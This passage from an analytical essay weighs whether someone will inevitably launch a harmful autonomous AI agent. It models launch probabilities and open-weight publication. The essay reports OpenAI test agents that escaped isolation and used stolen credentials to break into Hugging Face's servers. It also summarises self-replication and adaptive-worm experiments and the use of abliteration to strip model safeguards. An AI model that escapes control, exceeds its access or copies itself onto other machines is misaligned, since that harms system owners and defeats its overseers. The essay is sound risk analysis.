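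### An escape that nobody chose

By contrast, nobody chose to release the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), OpenAI had instructed its models to attempt "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" in a supposedly isolated test, and had turned off some of their safeguards. The agents got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, apparently to obtain information that would help with the task. Asking OpenAI's staff to defer to more pessimistic colleagues before launching an agent would therefore not have prevented the break-in.

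*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work on AI and cryptocurrency, uses the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" both for agents that people deliberately set loose and for agents that escape. A single term makes sense for anyone trying to shut an agent down, because the problem is much the same either way. But preventing another case requires knowing whether somebody wanted the agent to be free.

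### Evidence of optimism

The best evidence about motives comes from Hu and colleagues' interviews with 13 people who had experience deploying agents on cryptocurrency networks. Their main motive was trust. They saw removing human control as a safety measure, because a person who holds the keys to a fund can run off with the money. "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do", one of them said. Another had built an agent with email and Twitter accounts that its own developer could not open.

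This is the kind of optimism the model assumes, but it isn't independent. The interviewees belong to one community and share a theory about what makes systems trustworthy, so their errors probably overlap. They are also a selective sample. Many worked for organisations that build or sell this technology, and the researchers found them by contacting known developers and asking for referrals. Someone planning to do harm is unlikely to have agreed to take part.

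Commercial motives may be less dangerous than they sound, at least at first. Qu and colleagues expect early makers to share a wallet with their agents or take a cut of the earnings, and a maker who shares a wallet can cut off the agents' money. But they also argue that a more independent agent might earn more, because no single company could suspend it. Good intentions offer limited protection once an agent is running, because an agent that must pay its own costs may drift into spam or fraud if those pay better.

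None of the five projects described here, from ChaosGPT to the file-sharing servers, is a clear case of malice. Their makers mostly appear to have been curious or confident, which suggests optimism more than anything else. But even if these five were a random sample of launches, finding no malicious one would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a malicious share of up to 45%. They are also far from random, because all five became public, most come from cryptocurrency, and a malicious actor has good reason to stay quiet.

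Telling optimism from recklessness is harder still, because someone who privately expects some harm can give the same optimistic reasons in public as someone who expects none. Most of what is known is about the people who built these systems, and very little is known about the people who installed Automaton, although they decided to run its agents.

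## Whether a single release is enough to do serious harm

The formula gives the chance that somebody launches a harmful agent, but a single launch may not do serious harm. ChaosGPT posted some tweets, and all but one of Spore.fun's agents had stopped running within five months. In the model, the first launch is decisive, as Austin's shipment of rabbits was. Whether that holds for AI agents depends mostly on whether they can copy themselves faster than people remove them.

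### Decisive launches, cumulative harm and duds

A single release may do serious harm if the agent causes great damage at once or spreads until no one can remove it. Harm may instead grow with the number of releases, as with spam, where each extra agent makes things a little worse. A release may also come to little because the agent breaks down, runs out of money or is switched off.

If one launch is enough to do serious harm, the formula needs no change, and P is the chance of the harm itself. Persuasion then does little to reduce the risk in a large group. With 10,000 actors and the plainly bad launch from earlier (V* = −3), halving each actor's chance of misjudging it still leaves a 99.9% chance that at least one of them launches.

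If harm grows with the number of launches, what matters most is the expected number of launches, N times p. Halving everyone's chance of error now halves the expected harm. The chance of some harm is still P, but it matters much less than the total. The boldest actor no longer decides the outcome for everyone, and each actor who holds back prevents some harm whatever the others do.

If most launches fizzle, a launch counts only when it takes hold. Call the chance of that s. The formula becomes

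P = 1 − (1 − ps)^N.

If one launch in 100 takes hold, 10,000 actors carry the same risk as 100 actors whose launches always do.

| Actors able to launch (V* = −3) | Chance of at least one launch | Expected number of launches | Chance that one takes hold, if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.6% | 0.135 | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 1.35 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 13.5 | 12.6% |

V* is now an average over harmless and disastrous outcomes. A launch with an average value of −3 might do nothing 99 times in 100 and have a value of −300 the other time. Past launches are a poor guide to this risk, because fifty in a row would be harmless about 60% of the time.

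If an agent copies itself, the harm a single launch can do depends largely on R, a term from epidemiology that here means the average number of new copies each copy makes before it stops running. If R is below 1, every launch eventually dies out, after producing an average of 1 / (1 − R) copies, counting the original. That is 2 copies at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. Total harm then grows with the number of launches. If R is above 1, a single launch can keep growing until it runs short of suitable machines.

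Even if each copy of an agent makes more than one new copy on average (R > 1), the agent may die out early through bad luck. If the number of new copies each one makes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events, a release with R = 2 dies out about 20% of the time and one with R = 1.1 about 82% of the time. But across ten separate releases with R = 1.1, there is an 86% chance that at least one survives. A release can therefore succeed after a string of failures even if the technology hasn't changed.

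An agent could also do serious damage without copying itself, for instance by breaking into one important system. But people can usually find and switch off a single agent, so irreversible harm is more likely to involve copying. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes outcomes ranging from a minor annoyance, such as a particularly malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks, and warns that they may be especially difficult to reverse.

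### Replication on cheap devices

Autonomous replication means that an AI agent copies itself to new machines and keeps the copies running without human help. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested how close small open models are to doing this outside data centres. They focused on cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

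An agent that replicates has to find another machine, gain the right to run programs on it, get a model working there, and repeat the process from there. Getting a model working is harder than it sounds because each kind of hardware needs different software and produces different errors. Zhou and Freeman had a model with 9 billion parameters (weights) try this step, and it succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, the model installed a different small model rather than itself.

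When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at this job rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. Giving the small model access to advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, made no difference, because the small model couldn't identify which questions to send.

Zhou and Freeman then checked whether such devices could run anything useful. They bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them, because no single box had enough memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour.

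The closest thing to full replication took place on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when chaining them together. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

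The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out two large limitations of this result. The machines accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the success rate as an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. The imitation devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server while a much smaller model spread between the machines. Switching off that one server would have stopped the process.

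An agent with no such weak point would need a small model to manage the whole cycle from the devices it had taken over. Nobody has yet shown a small model doing this. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Saxton also put a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

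Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They think a replicator built on such a model would spread slowly, taking days to double its number of copies. In May 2026, a team at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, demonstrated self-replication on larger machines. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that in under three hours, from a single prompt, an open model with 27 billion parameters broke into three deliberately vulnerable servers in turn and started a working copy of itself on each.

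Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, thought that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software started the agents, and that the researchers explicitly told the agents to spread and left the target machines open (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). All three objections matter to whether an AI would escape of its own accord. For a deliberate launch, only the open machines matter much, since whoever launches an agent can start it and tell it to spread.

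### Why a launch would probably fail

Nolan notes that some of the most capable models may have more than 5 trillion parameters and have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. Jeff Watkins, an AI executive interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that replication by something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos was "not currently feasible" because of the resources it would need. A smaller model used in Palisade's experiments still took up about 119 gigabytes, and moving that much data around a monitored company network is likely to attract attention. Even a model small enough for household devices takes up several gigabytes, so an internet provider might notice if a TV box suddenly began sending and receiving that much data.

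A copy may run out of suitable targets before it runs out of time. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in 10 days, so a success rate of 1 in 200 would put R above 1. But it would need 240 reachable machines with the right chips, which few servers exposed to the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

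Those servers would also have better defences than the test machines, which had no intrusion detection and stored login details where the agent could find them. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such environments to "soft jelly". He expected even a medium level of monitoring to make the outcome far less scary. OpenAI's escaped agents got into Hugging Face's real servers, but Hugging Face caught them. The episode therefore supports O'Reilly's point about monitoring as much as it counts against trusting companies' defences in general.

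An agent on the loose also has to pay for computing power or steal it. Stealing it from household devices yields surprisingly little. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that owed nothing to AI models of this kind, at its peak included more than two million machines, many of them cheap TV boxes. 华尔街见闻 reports Zhou and Freeman's calculation that two million such devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but with only as much computing power as 40 H100s, a standard data-centre chip. At the prices Air and colleagues give, anyone could rent that many for $100 to $160 an hour. (The network would still be dangerous, since two million devices can flood a website with traffic without any intelligence at all.)

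Agents may find it harder to pay for computing power as AI improves. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects computing power to become more expensive because each chip will do more valuable work. Patel estimates that if one H100 chip could run the equivalent of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the price at the time. An agent as good as the best could presumably earn enough to pay the higher rent, but one running on an older open model could not, because it would be bidding against companies whose models did better work on the same chip.

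The other reason to expect a released agent to fail is that defenders will have stronger AI. In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, that the lead of closed models, which he put at about six months, limits the danger of an AI takeover by open ones. If companies had their own models under control, those models would have six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy before an equally capable open model appeared. Alexander expects defenders to have the advantage even after that. He concedes that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so companies have not met the condition his argument depends on.

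Alexander makes a different argument about criminals. He expects a first small disaster, a "foreshock", to lead to restrictions long before AI-assisted hacking could take down the internet, because governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has happened. This is plausible for an agent that replicates slowly. If it started on one device and doubled every three days, it would take about nine weeks to reach two million devices.

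The argument is weaker where the early damage is invisible or the later damage comes too soon. Alexander makes an exception for a superintelligent AI, which would try to stay hidden until it was ready. He also concedes that AI might go from doubling the effectiveness of a bioterrorist attack to multiplying it a thousandfold before anyone attempted an attack in between. Replication adds a further difficulty, because a ban imposed after the first outbreak would not remove the copies already running.

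### What could keep an agent going

Several of these obstacles shrink as models improve. As the model size needed for replication falls, there is less data to move and more machines can run the model, so the number of possible targets rises. Air and colleagues point out that the 27-billion-parameter model they used is small enough to run on consumer hardware. The signs of an intrusion are also easier to miss at companies that own the right chips, because they often move large models around and another transfer may look like ordinary work.

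Patching is a less reliable defence against AI agents than it was against older worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. WannaCry relied on weaknesses chosen in advance, so people could halt it by fixing them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published in June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that devised a separate attack for each machine it encountered. It ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over, so it needed no model company's permission to continue. They tested it on a network of Windows, Linux and household devices, in what Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* describes as an isolated virtual environment. Like the other experiments, this test is better evidence of what an agent can do when it finds a weakness than of how often it would find one on real networks.

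Such a worm has no central point to switch off, so people would have to clean up each machine, and any copy they missed could start the spread again. The owners of cheap devices may not notice an infection, and the makers rarely issue security updates. A six-month warning helps only if somebody uses it to fix these devices. Defenders can still stop the worm without finding every copy if they keep R below 1. Rules such as Britain's ban on weak default passwords help by making each new infection harder.

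An agent can also avoid the problem of size by copying itself without its model. The essay *Personality self-replicators* considers agents like OpenClaw, whose instructions and memory fit into a few text files. A copy needs only those files and access to somebody else's model. The essay compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses and does not expect it to threaten humanity's existence. These agents would be quick to copy but, like Automaton's, would depend on outside suppliers. An agent that could switch between several model providers would be harder to stop.

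A replicating agent might not improve by evolution. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can in principle reproduce, mutate and adapt to narrow niches. But selection also reduced their mutation rates, and a model can lower its own rate to zero, which might halt its evolution. Hintze judges that a large model cannot yet reproduce by training a child model on its own output, for technical and economic reasons. An escaped agent might therefore fall further behind the defenders' models each month. But some agents in Palisade's tests chose to download their model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the previous machine, and an agent that can do this could presumably catch up by downloading newer models as they come out.

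### Which case the evidence fits

For now, a launched agent would most likely achieve little. The experiments succeeded against machines with weak defences or none, and the small models that could run on household devices still failed to complete the steps in sequence. When Zhou and Freeman published in October 2026, nobody had found a full replicator in the wild. Most near-term harm will probably grow with the number of launches. Watkins, for instance, is more worried about criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks than about a model roaming the internet.

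Even with R below 1, that kind of harm would increase if agents could reliably earn enough to cover their operating costs, because each would last longer and do more damage before it stopped. But preventing one launch would still prevent only that launch's share of the total harm.

One launch would be enough if R rose above 1 on ordinary devices. The clearest warning would be a small model that completed the whole replication cycle from machines it had taken over, with normal passwords in place and no stronger model directing it. A replicator in the wild that survived a serious attempt to remove it would be better evidence, but it would come late. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026), Zhou and Freeman would treat a growing number of slow replicators as a sign that faster ones, able to break into better-protected machines, were coming. They recommend making systems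 harder to infect and also preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).

The risk could rise well before any single launch became likely to take hold. With 10,000 actors and V* = −3, if the share of launches that take hold rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the chance of at least one taking hold would rise from 12.6% to 74%, even though nine launches in ten would still fail.

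## Whether open weights make a harmful release unavoidable

The 10,000 potential launchers in that example can act only because somebody has published a model for them to run. The argument that open weights make a harmful launch unavoidable therefore starts with the claim that some developer will eventually publish a model capable enough to run a dangerous agent. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. The conclusion is that so many people will then be able to launch a dangerous agent that one of them will.

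A launch is unavoidable if it would happen whatever anyone decided. The argument may support only a weaker claim. A launch may be likely given how developers and downloaders behave now, but preventable if they behaved differently, or it may be coming anyway and publishing weights makes it happen sooner. The difference matters because someone who believes a launch is unavoidable has no reason to hold back and can only prepare for the damage.

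### Two decisions, one inside the other

Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers could each publish a capable enough model, and that each independently does so with probability 10%. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If one of the ten is certain to abstain, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9^9, or 61%.

Suppose also that publication enables 10,000 people to launch an agent, and that each has a 0.135% chance of doing so, which is the chance that a naive actor launches when the launch is plainly bad (V* = −3). At least one of them will then almost certainly launch, so the overall chance of a launch is practically the same as the chance of publication.

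| Situation | Chance of a launch |
|---|---|
| Ten developers at 10%, 10,000 downloaders at 0.135% | 65% |
| One developer abstains | 61% |
| Five developers abstain | 41% |
| Every developer is half as likely to publish | 40% |
| Every downloader is half as likely to launch | 65% |
| Only 1,000 people can launch | 48% |

Halving every developer's chance of publishing the weights cuts the risk of a launch by more than a third, while halving every downloader's chance of launching an agent barely changes it. In effect, the developers decide whether an agent is launched, even if none of them wants that to happen.

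A developer who is about to publish a capable model can lower the chance that one becomes available from 100% to 61% by holding back. The remaining 61% is the chance that somebody else publishes one, so in 39% of cases holding back prevents the release. The risk falls by much less, from 65% to 61%, when a developer who would probably have held back anyway becomes certain to do so.

Which developer abstains also matters. If one of the ten is 90% likely to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 96%. That chance stays at about 96% if one of the cautious developers abstains, but falls to 61% if the bold one does.

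A launch after publication is nearly certain only under two assumptions, and both may be wrong. The first is that downloaders err independently. If their errors correlate at 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, the chance of a launch after publication is 80%, and the overall chance of a launch is 52%. The second is that every launch takes hold. If only one in 100 does, the overall chance of a launch that takes hold is about 8%. Halving the downloaders' chance of launching would then roughly halve that figure, so their judgement would matter as much as the developers'.

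### Who is willing to publish

Several developers have been willing to publish open weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, lists 18 key open-weight releases by eight developers from February 2023 to August 2026. Meta made four of the eight releases up to the end of 2024 and none of the ten since. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested it might keep future ones closed, citing "novel safety concerns".

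Chinese companies made nine of the ten releases since the start of 2025, and OpenAI made the other. Meta's retreat is about as close as anyone has come to a real test of the effect of one developer's restraint, and it did not interrupt the supply of strong open models.

Weights can also leak after a developer has chosen to restrict them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on the forum 4chan.

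Still, AI Frontiers, which argues for openness, concedes that open models at the frontier aren't inevitable, because building them takes immense amounts of capital and computing power. If further progress depends mostly on scale, only a few rich companies will be able to build them, and those companies may not keep releasing them openly.

The calculation also leaves out developers' influence on each other. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous a bad actor could make it. It concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, and released it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this baseline a moving target in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable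 evaluations.

OpenAI's reasoning makes sense for a single release, because a model that adds nothing to what people can already download does no extra harm. But small additions can accumulate. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, OpenAI's tests found that gpt-oss could add to existing biological risk, and that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. If every developer compares its model with a rival's latest release, models can become much more dangerous over several releases without anyone approving the total increase.

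### How far behind open models are

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about two months to ten, depending on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, and its lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag may be longer.

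Open models lag further behind the frontier in some areas that bear on autonomous agents. Epoch AI's collection of estimates, *Open-weight models*, puts the average lag in 2026 at four months, but the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AISI, put the hacking lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a larger lag on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). One possible reason is that developers tune open models to the public tests.

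An unsupervised agent has to work for a long time without getting stuck, so the length of task a model can finish may be the most relevant measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones on this measure. It also estimates that the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. Two fitted curves are limited support for that forecast, particularly if open models improve partly by learning from closed ones, which would make it hard to overtake them.

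A lag of a few months between closed and open models delays when a dangerous capability becomes downloadable but does little to prevent it. An agent also needs only a model good enough for its task, even if better ones exist. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. At the time, GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the best closed models in hacking.

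However, the 10,000 potential launchers may not appear on the day of publication. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. At the H100 rental prices given earlier, 64 chips would cost about $115,000 to $185,000 a month, which a company could afford but few hobbyists could. The number of people able to run a model of that ability grows as smaller models catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. For any given level of ability, a dozen or so organisations might be able to launch an agent at first, and many thousands of people a year later.

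### Removing safeguards and adding abilities

Users have already removed the safeguards from most open models useful enough to justify the effort. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions, including hundreds of gpt-oss. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Only one person has to do this for each model, because everyone else can download the result. Removing safeguards is therefore another unilateralist situation, which falls between publishing the weights and launching an agent.

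Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and that the model refused none.

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering. One method, called unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from the weights instead of training the model not to reveal it. Other methods are meant to stop people from retraining the model for harmful purposes. Critics have found that these methods either weaken useful abilities or can be defeated by a determined user, although Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss them. Anthropic and the research firm AE Studio have worked on modular training strategies, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists among promising ways to make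 open models safer.

Even weak safeguards may deter casual users, who won't always look for an altered version of the model. But a well-meaning person who launches an agent may never trigger those safeguards. Refusals cover requests that look harmful, and a request to earn an honest living and rent another server doesn't look harmful. Automaton's users didn't need to remove any safeguards. To prevent that kind of launch, a tamper-resistant model would have to be unable to operate unsupervised for long, and most buyers now want models that can.

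A published model can also gain abilities that nobody could have tested for before its release. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, when nobody outside the leading laboratories knew how to make such a model reason at length before it answered. By February 2025, people could cheaply teach this to models they had already downloaded, using a public set of about 1,000 worked examples called s1. Better agent software can have a similar effect without changing the weights.

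Tests before publication measure what a model can do with current methods, but people can keep finding ways to get more out of it for as long as copies exist. Developers can allow for some of this by fine-tuning the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but they can't test methods that nobody has invented. A developer might correctly judge that its model can't support a dangerous agent, yet new methods could make that possible eight months later. This undermines the idea that publication is safe as long as open models are less capable than closed ones, since people can apply what they learn from closed models to open models already in circulation.

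### Whom withholding delays

If a model will soon have substitutes anyway, withholding it might mainly hurt people who would have used it well. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses this possibility by considering three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, train their own model on a closed one's outputs, or use a foreign release. Defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software, often lack these options. Opportunistic adversaries misuse whatever is easy to get.

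When a developer withholds a model, each group finds an adequate substitute after a random time. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding one is constant over time, at a rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Later access counts for less, at a discount rate ρ. The total discounted access that a group can expect is then

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

A group with a higher λ gets more access. Withholding therefore gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey calls this result access inversion.

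In Commey's illustrative example, adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for access and defenders wait 1.43 years, with a discount rate of 0.35 a year. Under withholding, adversaries then get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. Immediate publication would give both groups the maximum of 2.86, adding 0.95 for defenders but only 0.77 for adversaries.

This doesn't show that the developer should publish. Opportunistic adversaries have almost no other route to the capability, so publication gives them nearly the full 2.86. Sophisticated adversaries may also do more harm with a given capability than defenders can prevent. Unlike withholding, publication can't be reversed if it turns out badly.

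Commey works out how quickly adversaries must find substitutes before publication becomes the better policy, assuming that harm rises in proportion to access. First take the net cost of publishing if sophisticated adversaries had no other route at all. Divide it by the total harm they would do with immediate access, and call the result θ. Publication is better once adversaries would get more than that share of their maximum access anyway, which happens when

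λ / (λ + ρ) > θ.

With the same discount rate and θ at 0.5, publication is better if adversaries would find a substitute within 2.9 years on average. With θ at 0.8, that limit falls to about 8.6 months. If θ is 1 or more, withholding is better however quickly they would find one. Widespread opportunistic misuse or a large irreversible loss can push θ that high, so knowing that serious adversaries will get the capability anyway isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

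For autonomous agents, the opportunistic group probably matters most. Commey is describing attackers, but a hobbyist who launches an agent because the tools are free is in much the same position, with neither stolen weights nor the means to train a model. The irreversible loss also matters more for agents, because it would include an agent that spreads until nobody can remove it. Commey treats this as a single expected loss, and the answer depends on how large one assumes it to be.

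A fuller version of the model compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with removable safeguards is best in 43.6% of them. Giving selected defenders the model first and publishing later is best in 31.3%, gated access in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. Gated access is best in 38.2% of the combinations where the severity of opportunistic misuse is in the highest quarter of its range, but in only 2.5% where it is in the lowest quarter.

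These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Gated access wins 7.7% of the time with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones. The model also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, but a single foreign release, such as Kimi K3, can supply everyone on the same day. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. A developer who cites substitutes as a reason to publish is usually guessing at two of them, namely how long sophisticated actors take to find a substitute and how many attackers only a public release would enable.

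### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. The model performed nearly as well as the best American models, and reports soon followed that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other companies and organisations published an open letter against such restrictions.

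Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories still think openness makes AI safer overall. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers will use, that many independent researchers can find flaws one company would miss, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

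The signatories could have cited Hugging Face's own experience that month. After OpenAI's agents broke in, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. Commey recounts that they first tried commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. They finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence away from outside companies. This shows that a defender can need a model that nobody else controls. But a company could arrange for such a model in advance, so it may not have to be available to everyone.

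Amodei replied on July 27 in a statement published by Anthropic, which had become the most prominent company not to sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and dozens of others had signed by then. Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied ever having sought a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

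Amodei disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The letter's claim is more plausible for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can send out a fix. Launched agents fall somewhere between the two, because people can patch servers fairly quickly, but the cheap household devices discussed earlier may never get a fix, however many researchers study the problem.

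Both sides had money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the worry, voiced by the Trump administration adviser David Sacks among others, that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release models. Companies that sell access to closed models benefit from scrutiny of open ones. But a chip maker sells more chips if everyone runs their own models, and a platform company may give a model away to undercut a competitor. Commey points out that a company can therefore withhold too much or publish too much, depending on how it makes its money. Some of these developers may not be judging a common value, as the unilateralist's curse assumes they are.

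Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has less obvious commercial reasons to defend open models. He worked with Guan and colleagues on the adaptive worm, which ran on open weights, and warns that malicious people could build self-replicating agents from models far less capable than the most advanced ones. Yet he opposes restricting open models and wants researchers to have more access to advanced AI, because they need it to build defences. The worm study supports him in one respect, since researchers could examine the threat in an isolated network before a criminal demonstrated it on a real one. But his argument is strongest for giving access to researchers, which doesn't require giving it to everybody. It is hard to decide who counts as a researcher, though, and releasing open weights avoids having to do so.

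*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay posted in February 2026, argues that nobody has a plan for losing control of open models. The protections that AI companies rely on fail once people can run an altered copy on their own hardware. Even if a company kept perfect control of its own systems, that would not stop other people from running agents on open weights with no precautions.

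The essay also recounts an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected that by the time open models became dangerous, governments and companies would have vastly more capable closed ones, which would discover and stop anyone building a weapon with an open model. This resembles Scott Alexander's argument that a six-month lead protects against open models. The essay argues that such protection would require surveillance of open-model users worldwide, which few leaders openly favour and no country could impose alone, and that closed models are probably not far enough ahead to provide it in time.

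That is a good objection to relying on closed models for protection. However, the lack of a plan means only that present arrangements would not prevent a harmful release, not that one is unavoidable. The essay calls open models an important public good and says its aim is to find alternatives to regulation while there is still time, which assumes that people can still affect the outcome. Amodei's proposal to test models before release is at least the beginning of a plan for future models, but it doesn't cover those already published and, as he concedes, would have to apply worldwide, including in China.

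### What withholding weights can achieve

Keeping every capable model closed would not prevent launches altogether. ChaosGPT ran on OpenAI's service, and anyone with an account and some agent software can still set an agent running and walk away. The provider can cut off the agent and every copy that depends on the same service, but it has to notice the agent first. That may be hard if the agent behaves like an ordinary customer, and the agent may do some damage in the meantime. A launch on a closed model is still much easier to end, so someone who wanted an agent to outlast any attempt to stop it would choose open weights.

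Partial restraint among developers mostly buys time. Suppose that the ten developers from the earlier example face the same choice every six months, with a 10% chance of publishing each time:

| Developers who might publish | Average wait for a publication | Chance of one within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 months | 99.8% |
| 9 | 10 months | 99.7% |
| 5 | 15 months | 95.8% |
| 1 | 5 years | 46.9% |

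If one developer abstains for good, the first publication is delayed by less than a month on average. If half of them abstain, the delay is about five and a half months, but a publication within three years remains very likely. Nearly all developers would have to abstain to make a publication much less likely rather than just later.

The table assumes that the 10% chance never changes, which is the weakest part of the case for inevitability. A frightening near miss during the extra months could make developers much more cautious. The chance could also rise as training gets cheaper and new companies join in. Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on what defenders lose by waiting, as in Commey's model.

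No government currently seems likely to make all developers show the same restraint. American policy supports open-weight models, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. China promotes open models abroad while regulating public AI services at home. Commey notes that American controls on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Commey also notes that Chinese rules give nobody the power to recall copies held in other countries.

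On current policies, someone will probably publish a model capable enough to run a dangerous agent, if nobody has already, and someone will probably launch an agent with it. Neither is unavoidable, because so few organisations can publish such a model that two governments can still reach most of them.

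## Whether rational actors would correct for the curse themselves

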